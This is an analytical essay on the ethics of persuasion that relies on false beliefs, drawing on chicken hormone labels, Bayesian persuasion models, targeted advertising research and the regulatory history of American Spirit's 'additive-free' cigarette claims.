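# Persuasion through false beliefs and persuasion through true information: the ethics of manipulative targeting and how to measure it

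## True claims, false beliefs and how they combine in persuasion

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change another person's mind. It includes advertising, which is persuasion that somebody has paid to put in front of an audience, as well as health campaigns, election leaflets and sales talk. The obvious ethical question about all of these is whether the persuader tells the truth. Another is whether the person who buys, votes or gives up smoking in response does so because of a false belief, which can happen even when every claim in the message is true.

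Suppose an American producer has room for one phrase on a packet of chicken breasts, either "raised without antibiotics" or "no added hormones", and both are true. American farmers may give chickens antibiotics, so "raised without antibiotics" distinguishes this packet from some others, and a shopper who dislikes the use of antibiotics on farms has a reason to pay more for it. But "no added hormones" is true of every chicken sold lawfully in the US. The Food Safety and Inspection Service of the US Department of Agriculture, which approves such labels, explains in its guideline for producers that American regulators have approved hormones for beef cattle, pigs and lambs but none for poultry (FSIS, 2024). A shopper who pays more for "no added hormones" because she thinks other chickens were given hormones is paying for a difference that does not exist.

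Many shoppers make this mistake. In a survey by the National Chicken Council, a trade association, 77 percent of Americans believed that chicken contains added hormones or steroids. Wilson and Lusk (2020), in *Consumer Demand for Redundant Food Labels*, asked 1,122 American consumers what share of the country's broiler chickens receive artificial growth hormones. Only 17 percent picked the lowest of four ranges, 0 to 25 percent. FSIS approves "no added hormones" on poultry only if the label also states, prominently and on the same panel, that no hormones have federal approval for use in poultry, so shoppers who read the whole label will see the correction.

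### The vocabulary

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish a broad sense of "persuasion" from a narrow one. In the broad sense, persuading people means changing their minds in almost any way, including at gunpoint. In the narrow sense, it means giving them reasons they can reflect on and evaluate. The narrow sense makes persuasion innocent by definition, so the broad sense, excluding force, is more useful for comparing good and bad kinds. Persuasion through true information is influence that would still work if the target knew the relevant facts. Persuasion through false beliefs is influence that depends on the target having a mistaken belief relevant to the choice, whether the persuader created that belief or found it already there.

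Deception is intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief. Lying is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* starts from the dictionary definition, a false statement made with the intention to deceive, and notes that no definition is universally accepted. On any of the usual definitions, a person can deceive without lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) studies one way to do this, called paltering, which is the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression. Its opening example is President Clinton's statement in a January 1998 interview that "there is not a sexual relationship" between himself and Monica Lewinsky. The statement was accurate because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months before.

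American advertising law can also apply to true claims that mislead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which polices deceptive business practices, told Congress in a policy statement that the statute defines a false advertisement as one "misleading in a material respect", so literal truth is not a complete defence.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, regardless of what the person spreading it knows or intends. Someone who recommends a bogus cure in good faith spreads misinformation but does not deceive anyone in the strict sense.

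Manipulation is the hardest of these words to define. Roughly, it is influence that is neither force nor fair persuasion, but philosophers disagree about how to improve on that description. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) covers that account alongside others based on trickery or pressure. Whichever account is right, manipulation does not always need a false belief, so false beliefs may not be the only thing that makes influence wrong. A teenager who nags for a new phone conceals nothing. A surgeon who says an operation has a 90 percent survival rate, rather than a 10 percent fatality rate, states the odds correctly, although some evidence suggests that more patients will then agree to it.

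### Is the claim true, and is the belief true?

People often confuse whether a claim is true with whether the belief it produces is true, and the phrase "false advertising" encourages this. Treating these as separate questions gives four combinations.

| | The person acts on a true belief | The person acts on a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | "Raised without antibiotics" on chicken, for a shopper who wants farmers to use fewer antibiotics | "No added hormones" on chicken, for a shopper who thinks other chicken contains them |
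| **The claim is false** | An invented crash statistic in a campaign against texting at the wheel | A seller's assurance that a car's faulty transmission works well |

The used car is a case of plain fraud. True claims that rely on false beliefs are surprisingly common on food packets. In 2015 a manufacturer labelled its salt as free of genetically modified ingredients, although salt is a mineral and has no genes. Wilson and Lusk note that the Food and Drug Administration later gave almost exactly this case as an example of a statement that may be false or misleading. They also describe experiments on a soup that was truthfully labelled as reduced in sodium but was still high in it. People who knew less about nutrition were more likely to think the soup was healthy.

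The table simplifies the case of the invented statistic. Suppose a road-safety campaign puts up posters with a made-up claim that texting drivers are fifty times more likely to crash. A driver who reads one and puts his phone away is acting on a true belief, that texting at the wheel is dangerous, but he has also picked up a false belief about the size of the risk. If the true figure would also have persuaded him, the false one made no difference to what he did. If only the inflated figure would have persuaded him, the effect depended on his mistake, and the campaign used a false belief to bring him to a true conclusion. The poster's wording does not settle which of these happened, because the answer may differ from one driver to another.

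The same is true of the chicken label, for which there is some evidence. In Wilson and Lusk's study, 58 percent of respondents would pay more for chicken with the "no added hormones" label than for identical chicken without it, and the average premium was 31 cents, or about 20 percent. The premium was roughly 24 cents lower among people who had worked on a farm or came from a family that had owned one, though that estimate is imprecise. The researchers then showed everyone an official explanation of the hormone rule and asked for prices again. Forty-three percent lowered their premium, as we would expect if they had been paying extra because of a false belief, but more than 30 percent raised theirs. The median premium fell from 13 cents to 9, the average rose to 34 cents, and 55 percent of respondents were still willing to pay something extra.

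The prices were hypothetical, and no comparison group answered twice without reading the explanation, so some of the change may be noise. Even after reading the explanation, only 49 percent answered the question about hormones correctly. Still, the false belief seems to account for part of the label's appeal, and something else, perhaps just reassurance, seems to account for the rest.

### Creating a mistake and exploiting one

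A persuader can benefit from a false belief without having caused it. Rogers and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, good enough. He wants her to think he has alternatives, because she will then ask for less. He can create this false belief with true statements, by telling her that more than a hundred people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. Or Claire may remark, before he has said anything, that he must have many other qualified candidates, and he can exploit her existing mistake by keeping quiet.

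A "no added hormones" label on chicken is true but can still persuade through a false belief. Springer Mountain Farms, a chicken brand, says on its website that no chicken sold or raised in the United States receives added hormones, and that it prints the claim because many consumers are unaware of this. A shopper who worries about hormones wrongly believes that both this chicken and competing brands contain added hormones. The label can be seen as a service to her because it corrects her belief about this chicken, but she is willing to pay extra because of her belief about the other brands, which only the small print addresses. The label therefore exploits her mistake. It may also create that mistake in a shopper who had never thought about hormones, because companies don't usually advertise leaving out something that no competitor uses.

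Observers tend to judge silence about a mistake less harshly than actively causing one. But Rogers and colleagues point out that exploiting a mistake works only on people who happen to hold the mistaken belief and do not ask a question that would expose it. The recruiter, for example, has to wait for Claire's remark. Targeting, which means using data about people to choose who sees a message, can remove the need to wait.

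Every shopper who passes a shelf can see the label on it. If the survey figures hold, about 17% of those shoppers have a roughly correct idea of how often chickens receive hormones. An advertiser who could guess from browsing records which people worry about hormones in chicken could show the label's true claim only to them, without changing a word or creating any false belief. Well-informed people, who might have complained or corrected their friends, would never see the advertisement.

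How far advertisers can do this depends partly on what data they hold. Susser and colleagues trace the change from early search advertising, which matched advertisements to the words a person typed, to advertising aimed at individuals, whom companies recognise from site to site using cookies, small files stored in their browsers. They list interests, emotional states, habits and beliefs among the things people disclose along the way. They also cite the computer scientists Irfan Faizullabhoy and Aleksandra Korolova, who showed in 2018 that an advertiser could get round Facebook's limits on narrow targeting and reach a single chosen person.

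One troubling commercial example concerns moods rather than beliefs. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the purpose was to target advertisements. A company that can infer from someone's posts that she feels useless can probably also infer that she is afraid of hormones, though the episode does not show anyone seeking out people with false beliefs.

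### How online advertising works

An advertiser on a large platform supplies an advertisement, a budget, some description of the audience and a goal, such as sales. Each time a user opens a page or an app, the platform automatically auctions the advertising space on it. The delivery system, the software that decides which users see an advertisement, estimates how likely this user is to click or buy and multiplies that chance by what the advertiser will pay for the result. If one advertiser offers $20 per sale and the software estimates a 0.5 percent chance of a sale, the offer is worth 10 cents and beats a rival's offer of $5 with a 1 percent chance, which is worth 5 cents. Real auctions add further terms, such as a score for quality. The platform then records what the user does and uses the record to improve its predictions. The advertiser receives a count of clicks and sales, but this count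 overstates the advertisement's effect because some buyers would have bought anyway. An experiment can measure the effect by randomly assigning some people to the advertisement and withholding it from others. Lift is the rate of the outcome among people assigned the advertisement minus the rate among comparable people who were not. If 3 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second buy, the lift is one percentage point.

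Software that favours likely buyers will favour mistaken people whenever their mistake makes them more likely to buy. This happens even though beliefs are not part of the process, and even if nobody at the platform or the advertiser decided to look for mistaken people. The influence still depends on a false belief, but it is doubtful whether it amounts to deception, since deception requires an intention.

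Persuasion through false beliefs raises three questions without obvious answers. The first is whether it works better than persuasion through true information. A persuader who is free to mislead has more messages to choose from, but true messages may have an advantage because the facts support them. The second is what, if anything, is wrong with persuading people through their false beliefs when every statement made to them was accurate, when they already held those beliefs, or when they have good reason to accept the conclusion. The third is how to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart in a system that records only clicks and sales. An advertisement that informs people and one that exploits their confusion can produce the same lift, so separating them requires measuring how much of the lift disappears when people learn the facts.

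## Why a persuader free to mislead might win: the prosecutor and the judge

Suppose two companies sell the same vitamin pill. The first allows only accurate claims in its advertisements, and the second allows any claim. The second company can print everything the first can, and it can also falsely claim that the pill prevents colds. On this argument, the freedom to mislead helps the second company when the most persuasive advertisement is false, and makes no difference when it is accurate.

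The argument compares persuaders rather than messages. Even if true claims beat false ones nine times out of ten, the company free to mislead would do at least as well as one limited to the truth, because it could use the true claims in those nine cases. A bigger problem is that the argument assumes shoppers react to an advertisement the same way whoever runs it. If they know the free company will say anything, they may stop believing its accurate claims too.

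### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50 percent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor cannot lie, because the law makes him report the full result of any investigation he orders. But he decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

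The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 defendants in every 100 if the investigation always finds the truth. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation, one that reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A "guilty" report is then right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people in every 100. He can't get more convictions than that, because if the investigation implicated one more innocent person, a "guilty" report would be wrong more often than right and she would acquit everyone.

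The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and why. After a "guilty" report she puts the chance of guilt at 50 percent, and after an "innocent" report she puts it at zero. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the report. Her average belief stays the same under any investigation she understands. If a "guilty" report would raise her belief, an "innocent" report has to lower it, and under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the rises and falls cancel out on average. She also gets 70 cases in 100 right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without listening, so the prosecutor has not made her decisions worse overall.

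Now suppose the judge is mistaken about the investigation. She still thinks it clears 4 in 7 innocent people, but it clears none, so every report reads "guilty". She gives each report an even chance of being right and convicts all 100 defendants, so she now decides only 30 cases correctly. Her average belief in guilt has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, although the reports contain no information. If she had thought the investigation cleared every innocent person, the same reports would have made her certain of guilt.

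So a persuader can shift the average belief of a mistaken audience but not of a correctly informed one, though he can still profit from choosing when the informed audience's belief goes up and when it goes down. Being correctly informed is a demanding condition, since the judge needs to know both how common guilt is and how the reports come about. The 30 innocent people she convicts in the original example are an awkward case for the distinction between true information and false beliefs. She would acquit them if she knew the facts, but she isn't mistaken about anything, only uncertain, because the prosecutor has kept her that way.

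Kamenica and Gentzkow compare the prosecutor to tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking. The companies can limit how precise the studies are, but may find it hard to suppress the results. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating, including lying, gives the prosecutor a larger gain if the judge understands the situation. If he could announce "guilty" without investigating, he would do so every time, and a judge who knew this would ignore him and acquit everyone, so he would get no convictions instead of 60. The freedom to lie helps him only if the judge doesn't realise he has it, and the same is true of the vitamin company that is free to mislead.

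### Models in which the audience is mistaken

The mistaken judge was wrong about where her evidence came from, but people can also be wrong about what evidence means. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who leave the facts alone and offer an interpretation of them. In its main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and her next three succeeded. An investor who assumes that her chance of success has stayed the same, and who started with no idea what it was, gives her sixth company a 57 percent chance. Suppose that is the right way to read her record. A persuader who wants the investor's money says that the entrepreneur changed after her second failure, so only the last three companies count. On that reading, the chance is 80 percent.

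The investor adopts whichever story makes the record more likely. This exact record had a probability of 1.7 percent if the entrepreneur's chance of success never changed, and 8.3 percent if it changed after the second company. The false story makes the record about five times as likely as the true one does because the persuader chose where to put the change after seeing the record. A longer record may not protect the investor, since it gives the persuader more places to put the change.

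This result depends on the investor being naive. He doesn't come up with his own stories, discount a story because the person telling it wants his money, or allow for the persuader having chosen it after seeing the results. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that the main results hold under milder versions of these assumptions. They also find that a persuader does better when he can tell different people different stories in private, as targeted advertising allows.

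Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, consider buyers who don't realise how much the seller knows. An online platform offers a user one product at a time, each either good or worthless. She learns about a product only by buying it and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Some of the worthless products are "glossy": an attractive feature or a delayed cost hides the problem for a while. One example is mobile games that make money from in-game purchases and let new players succeed early. The user knows that glossy products exist, but she doesn't know that the platform has watched people like her and can tell which products are glossy.

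Suppose that half of all products are good, that half of the worthless ones are glossy, and that the gloss never fades. After a long time without bad news, the user reasons that a worthless product without gloss would have produced some by now. Hers must be either good, like half of all products, or glossy, like a quarter of them, so she puts the chance that it is good at two-thirds. In the model, the platform can charge her a price that matches this belief even when it knows the product is worthless.

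The platform's extra knowledge always raises its profits, but its effect on users depends on how long the gloss lasts. If the gloss fades quickly, bad news soon puts users off a glossy product, so the platform earns more by steering them towards good products, which benefits them. If the gloss lasts, the platform steers users towards glossy products and leaves them worse off. A larger catalogue can then increase the harm to users because it is more likely to contain a glossy product.

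In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) model a platform where some users make almost exactly the same error as the mistaken judge. Advertisements in the model carry real information, but they sometimes make a product look right for a person it doesn't suit. Naive users underestimate how often this happens, perhaps because they don't realise how closely advertisers tailor advertisements to them. Sophisticated users estimate it correctly. The platform can offer a free service with advertisements or a paid service without them.

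If everyone were sophisticated, the platform would choose the paid service. But unless the naive users' error is small, it chooses the free one and fills it with so many advertisements that the sophisticated users stay away. The naive users overrate the product, buy too much of it, and end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. The sophisticated users also end up worse off, although they see no advertisements, because the extra demand leads the manufacturer to raise its price for everyone. This outcome becomes more likely as misleading signals become more common.

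Dai and Koh (2024), in *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, also study harm that comes through prices, but they don't specify how advertising changes people's minds. They assume that an advertiser can pay to raise what a particular person is willing to spend, and that the cost grows with the square of the increase. In their example, what buyers will pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a monopolist who does not advertise charges 0.5. If advertising has to raise what everyone will pay by the same amount, the most profitable price is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the seller can choose whom to influence and by how much, the most profitable price rises to about 0.82. The seller charges the keenest buyers more and advertises to people who would otherwise drop out, raising what they will pay to the new price.

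If advertising raises a buyer's valuation from 0.7 to 0.82 and she pays 0.82, she loses 0.12 by her original valuation and nothing by her new one. Dai and Koh calculate welfare both ways, because an advertisement might really make a product more enjoyable. If it works by creating a false belief, the original valuation is probably the better guide. When the seller in their model can also decide how much buyers learn about whether the product suits them, the most profitable plan is "no information and all hype". But precise targeting does not have to hurt buyers. Someone who controlled the same advertising and wanted to help them could lower the price to about 0.27 by making it profitable for the monopolist to sell to more people.

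### Why true messages might persuade better

A persuader whose claims are true can often prove them. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) summarises a 1981 result from the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, that sellers with hard evidence tend to show it when nothing prevents them. The best sellers show their evidence, buyers think less of those who stay quiet, the next best then show theirs, and so on down, until buyers are well informed even though no seller set out to inform them.

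This works only if buyers know what to infer when a seller leaves out a claim. A shopper who reasons this way about "no added hormones" will wrongly suspect every packet of chicken without the phrase, because she doesn't know that all producers could truthfully print it.

Buyers can also check claims themselves. Matveenko and Starkov (2023), in *Sparking Curiosity or Tipping the Scales?*, analyse a firm whose customers can investigate a product, with some effort, before they buy it. In their introductory example, customers think there is a one in three chance that the product is of high quality, and an advertisement with favourable but fallible evidence raises this to two in three. Some customers who would have ignored the product now investigate it, and some who would have investigated it now buy it straight away. A firm that is confident in its product gains more from the first effect,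 while a firm that expects customers to find faults gains more from the second. Checking therefore favours true claims only when it is easy and the advertisement doesn't talk people out of it.

Easier fact-checking may also change what persuaders say. In Lukyanov and Safaryan's model, it makes a persuader who addresses a large public vaguer, because bold claims attract scrutiny. This result may not hold, because a special case in the paper contradicts the paper's own proof.

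Reputation is another reason to tell the truth. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses official reports that an interested party sometimes replaces with a message of its own, without the audience being able to tell. Suppose the judge relies on an investigation that always finds the truth, but the prosecutor sometimes overrides it and reports "guilty" regardless of what it found. If he does this in 3 cases out of 7, the judge sees 30 correct "guilty" reports and 30 false ones in every 100 cases, and she still convicts on all 60. If he does it any more often, a "guilty" report is more likely to be wrong than right, and she stops convicting altogether. A persuader in this position has to limit how often he lies, because his false reports are believable only if enough of the others are true.

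But the judge has to know roughly how often the prosecutor overrides the investigation. In a market, this means people have to discover past deceptions and connect them to the seller responsible. A company with a valuable brand has much more to lose from this than a seller who can open a new account under another name next week.

Repeat purchase works in a similar way, except that buyers learn from the product itself. A café that lies about its coffee loses the customer after one cup. The model of glossy products shows that this protection depends on how soon the fault appears, and for some claims it never does. Shoppers can't taste whether a chicken was given hormones, so they can pay extra for a hormone-free label for years without learning whether it is true. One-off purchases offer no protection either, because the seller has no later sale to that buyer to lose.

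Buyers may also be wary of the platform's motives. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues note that if users treated any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not exploit what it knew about glossy products. But real buyers may instead take targeting as a good sign. *Targeted Advertising as an Implicit Recommendation and Personal Data Opt-Out* (Ning, Shin and Yu, 2022) cites laboratory studies in which people who learned that an advertisement had been targeted using their browsing history took this as a recommendation and were keener to buy the product.

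In Ning and colleagues' model, buyers read advertisements this way but also understand that the advertiser may abuse their trust. When the price is fixed, the advertiser still sends some advertisements to people whom the product doesn't suit, even if it can predict their tastes perfectly. The advertisements sent to people whom the product does suit make the others credible, much as the guilty defendants make the prosecutor's case against the innocent ones credible. Buyers' rational suspicion therefore limits the deception but doesn't end it. If the advertiser can set the price, better prediction leads to more accurate targeting, but the advertiser raises the price until buyers gain nothing.

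A company that loses sales to a rival's lie has a reason to expose it, but whether competition corrects false claims depends on whether rivals offer new evidence or new interpretations. Earlier work by Kamenica and Gentzkow finds that everything is revealed when opposing lawyers compete by choosing which evidence to collect. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that if the lawyers instead compete by interpreting the same evidence, the jury may reach the verdict it would have given without any evidence. Each side can answer a damaging interpretation with one that makes the evidence look unsurprising, which leaves jurors no reason to change their minds. An honest witness can lose this contest because a story made to match a messy record often fits it better than the truth does.

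Rivals may also prefer not to correct a consumer's mistake. A chicken producer who explained that "no added hormones" applies to every brand would weaken a claim that it could use itself. In Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues' model, two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit. Advertising lets both firms charge more, because users who have seen different signals come to prefer different products.

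Finally, people are suspicious of unlikely claims. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an investor, Pat, who thinks that 20 percent of managed funds are good, and that a good fund has a 75 percent chance of high returns in any year and a bad one a 25 percent chance. He will invest in a fund only if he thinks it has at least a 50 percent chance of being good. A fund with high returns last year has a 43 percent chance, so he won't invest. His broker could tell him that high returns prove a fund is good. But if that were true, only 20 percent of funds would have had high returns, whereas Pat expects 35 percent to. The broker's story makes the fund's high returns more surprising, so Pat rejects it. A more modest story can raise his estimate to 57 percent, and he invests. If he had started out thinking that only 10 percent of funds were good, no story about last year's returns would have persuaded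 him.

In this model, the further a story would move someone's beliefs, the worse it generally fits what they already know. This gives true messages an advantage when the audience is already roughly right, but when the audience shares a popular mistake, it makes the mistake harder to correct. For example, a shopper who believes that most chicken contains hormones will find the label plausible and the correction odd.

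All these protections vary from person to person, which matters when an advertiser can choose its audience. Suppose it costs 10 cents to show someone a false advertisement and each sale brings in $5. If experience and suspicion mean that only one person in 100 would fall for it, showing it to everyone brings in 5 cents a view and loses money. If a delivery system can find a group in which one person in 20 would fall for it, it brings in 25 cents a view. True messages could therefore win in an experiment on a random sample of the public and still lose among the people a real advertiser pays to reach.

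## Additive-free cigarettes: a true claim that sells through a false belief

The Santa Fe Natural Tobacco Company of New Mexico advertised its Natural American Spirit cigarettes for years as "natural" and free of additives. American regulators did not dispute that the tobacco had no additives, but they objected that smokers wrongly took this to mean the cigarettes were safer. Unlike "no added hormones," which is true of all chicken, "additive-free" described a real difference between this brand and many other cigarettes.

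### The order of 2000

The FTC's *Complaint* (2000) quotes magazine advertisements from 1996 and 1997 that described American Spirit cigarettes as "100% chemical-additive-free, natural tobacco ... and nothing else". The quoted passages did not mention health, but the FTC alleged that they implied that the brand was less hazardous than comparable cigarettes with additives, and that the company had no reasonable basis for implying this. American Spirit smoke, like all cigarette smoke, contains carcinogens, tar and carbon monoxide.

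The company settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2000), issued on 12 June, allowed it to keep advertising its tobacco as additive-free but required any advertisement that did so to include the sentence "No additives in our tobacco does NOT mean a safer cigarette." The box around this disclaimer had to be at least 40 percent as large as the one around the federal health warning. The company could omit the disclaimer if it had sound scientific evidence that its cigarettes were materially less risky.

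This part of the order covered advertisements but not packets. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2000) notes that since early 1998 the packets had carried the company's own statement that it made no claim, "expressed or implied", that the cigarettes were less hazardous than others. In 2010 the company agreed with state attorneys general to add a second disclaimer to its advertising: "Organic tobacco does NOT mean a safer cigarette."

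### What the brand's smokers believed

By 2013 the first of these disclaimers had been in force for more than a decade. In 2013 and 2014, interviewers for the Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH), a large American survey, asked smokers whether their usual brand "might be less harmful, no different, or more harmful" than other brands. Pearson, Johnson and colleagues analysed the answers of 10,565 smokers in *Misperceptions of harm among Natural American Spirit smokers*. Among American Spirit smokers, 63.9 percent thought their brand might be less harmful, compared with 8.3 percent of smokers of other brands.

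Pearson and colleagues describe American Spirit smokers as "over 22 times more likely" to hold this belief, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentages differ by a factor of nearly eight. The lead author was due to testify as an expert witness against the company, though other researchers can obtain the PATH data and check the result. Pearson and colleagues say that no research has found the brand less harmful, which makes the belief unsupported rather than disproved.

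Forty-six percent of American Spirit smokers often thought about the harm tobacco was doing to them, compared with 35 percent of other smokers. The brand's market share rose more than sixfold between 2002 and 2013, while the disclaimers were in force.

A single round of interviews can't show whether the belief led people to the brand or the reverse. *Longitudinal relationship between relative harm perceptions, beliefs about organic and additive-free tobacco* (2023) used later rounds of PATH to follow smokers as they changed brands, and found signs of both. Smokers who believed that organic and additive-free tobacco was less harmful had 2.5 times the odds of switching to American Spirit by the next round. Among smokers who had not thought their old brand less harmful, those who switched to American Spirit had 19 times the odds of believing that their new brand was.

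The second figure probably overstates how many smokers' beliefs the brand changed, because the question was about the smoker's own brand. Someone who had always considered American Spirit safer than Marlboro would answer "no different" while she smoked Marlboro and "less harmful" after she switched, even though her beliefs had stayed the same.

Other evidence suggests that the underlying mistake exists apart from this brand's advertising. *Smokers' unprompted comments on cigarette additives during conversations about the genetic basis* reports on focus groups about nicotine addiction in which smokers brought up additives themselves. One woman said, "I don't think it's the tobacco that's killin' me," and blamed the chemicals that manufacturers put in.

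Words on a packet can also make smokers believe that a particular brand is less harmful. In *Effects of health-oriented descriptors on combustible cigarette and electronic cigarette packaging*, Sanders-Jackson, Tan and Yie showed 405 American daily smokers a packet of Absolute, a foreign brand they were unlikely to know. The packet carried either a health-oriented phrase ("100% organic", "all natural" or "no additives"), an ordinary marketing phrase such as "premium blend", or only the brand name. Compared with the name alone, the health-oriented phrases cut the odds of a more harmful rating by about 65 percent. They also raised smokers' stated likelihood of buying the brand by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Part of that increase may have come from people who like organic products for reasons other than safety, and people may not buy what they say they would.

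### Whether the disclaimers corrected the belief

In an experiment with a national sample of 1,114 American adults, 344 of them smokers, each person saw an American Spirit advertisement that called the cigarettes "organic", "natural", "additive-free", "light" or "regular", with or without a matching disclaimer. The choice of description changed perceived harm by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions, and "organic", "natural" and "additive-free" made the cigarettes seem less harmful. The disclaimers raised perceived harm by 0.25 standard deviations. These three descriptions also made smokers more interested in switching to such cigarettes, and the disclaimers did not reduce that interest.

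Survey participants were probably asked to look at an advertisement more carefully than they would in a magazine, so the disclaimers may have even less effect in ordinary life. In separate focus groups, some participants had not noticed the disclaimers, some said that people tend to ignore them, and a few doubted that they were entirely true. The wording may be part of the problem, because a smoker who thinks that additives are what makes smoking deadly learns from the disclaimer that she is wrong, but not that burning tobacco produces carcinogens even without additives.

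*Shifts in preference for Natural American Spirit and associated belief* (Pearson, Ganz and colleagues) found that the odds of an American Spirit smoker holding the belief fell by half between the first PATH interviews and the fourth round, which ended in 2018. Over the same period, the odds that a smoker preferred the brand rose by 60 percent. As a result, the number of American Spirit smokers who held the belief hardly changed. It was about 562,000 in the first round and about 580,000 in the fourth, a difference well within the margin of error.

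### The warning letter and the new wording

On 27 August 2015, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter, *Santa Fe Natural Tobacco Company, Inc. 8/27/15* (2015), which objected to the words "natural" and "additive free" on a different legal ground from the FTC's. The 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco bars anyone from selling a "modified risk" tobacco product without the agency's permission. A product counts as modified risk if its label or advertising suggests that it is less harmful than other tobacco products, or simply that it is free of some substance. The FDA therefore did not have to show that "additive free" misled anyone. The company needed permission to make the claim even if it was true and carried the FTC's disclaimer.

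The company and the FDA signed an agreement on 19 January 2017, which the company's lawyers later attached to the FTC's *Request for Informal Staff Guidance Regarding Santa Fe Natural Tobacco Company's Consent* (2017). The company would remove "additive free" and "natural" from its labels and advertising, but it could keep "Natural" in the brand name and print "Tobacco Ingredients: Tobacco & Water". By contrast, a smaller company, Nat Sherman, had to rename its Natural cigarettes, according to CSP Daily News in *Reynolds Gets Keep Natural Brand Name*. Robin Koval, who ran the anti-smoking organisation Truth Initiative, called the agreement "a gift to the tobacco industry" in a statement published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *FDA/Santa Fe Natural Tobacco*.

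The FDA's tobacco centre thought the new phrase needed no disclaimer, but the FTC's staff told the company in May 2017 that the phrase was very similar to "100% tobacco" and "pure tobacco", either of which would trigger the disclaimer under the 2000 order. The staff declined to give a definite answer without seeing whole advertisements.

Even removing such claims may not correct the belief. For *American Spirit Pack Descriptors and Perceptions of Harm*, researchers edited the words "Made with Organic Tobacco" and "100% Additive-Free" out of pictures of American Spirit packets and showed them to 857 people beside a packet of Marlboro Red. Between 35 and 59 percent still rated the edited packets as less harmful than the Marlboro packet. The name, the design or the brand's reputation must have contributed to this belief.

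The brand still has "Natural" in its name and advertises organic tobacco, and a rival, L&M, has adopted the phrase "tobacco & water". The FTC's order was due to end on 12 June 2020 unless the government had gone to court over a violation. *Sociodemographic and Smoking Characteristics Associated with Low Perceived Harm* (Drake, Starcevich and colleagues, 2025) used a later round of PATH and found that 34 percent of American Spirit smokers believed organic tobacco products to be less harmful, compared with 15 percent of all smokers. That question was about organic tobacco in general, so comparing its 34 percent with the earlier 64 percent does not measure progress.

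### How advertising researchers defined the problem

Academic work on advertising had described this kind of case long before the FTC took it up. In *Deception in Advertising* (1975), David Gardner proposed judging an advertisement by the impression it leaves. An advertisement deceives if that impression is false or potentially misleading and differs from the one a consumer with reasonable knowledge would have formed. Gardner distinguished outright lies, claims that mislead without further qualification, and "claim-belief interaction", in which the advertisement says nothing false but combines with consumers' existing beliefs and attitudes to leave them with a false belief about the product.

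"Additive-free" fits this description closely. It is true that the brand has no additives, but smokers who mistakenly believe that additives are what makes cigarettes dangerous conclude from the advertisement that the brand is safer.

Gardner's category does not separate an advertisement that adds to a mistake from one that merely benefits from it. Edward Russo, Barbara Metcalf and Debra Stephens drew that line in *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (1981), and proposed an experiment to find out on which side of it an advertisement falls:

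1. State the false belief that the advertisement might encourage, and establish that it is false.
2. Make a corrected version of the advertisement that removes or repairs the misleading part and leaves the rest alone.
3. Assign consumers at random to see the original, the corrected version or no advertisement.
4. Ask all of them about the belief.
5. Compare the groups. If the belief is more common after the original than after no advertisement, the advertisement increases it. If it is more common after the original than after the corrected version, but no more common than among people who saw nothing, the advertisement exploits it.

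Suppose that 40 percent of smokers who see no advertisement think additive-free cigarettes are safer. If 60 percent think so after seeing the advertisement, the advertisement has spread the false belief. If the figure stays at 40 percent but a corrected version of the advertisement lowers it to 15 percent, the original has left the false belief uncorrected, and the seller can profit from it.

The experiment with 1,114 adults comes close to this design, but it uses the "regular" advertisement instead of no advertisement. Compared with that advertisement, American Spirit's claims increased the false belief, although many smokers already held the more general false belief about additives. The test can miss exploitation when the correction is weak, because an advertisement counts as exploiting a belief only if the corrected version reduces that belief. If the disclaimer had changed nobody's mind,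 this second comparison would have found no exploitation, even though people were just as mistaken. The test also measures only beliefs, so an advertisement can fail it even if nobody buys the product because of the false belief.

### The legal test for deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which still sets out how the agency understands deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to mislead or that any particular person was misled.

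Literal truth is no defence because the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression rather than sentence by sentence. A reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. If an advertisement conveys two things to reasonable people and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The FTC also presumes that health claims are material.

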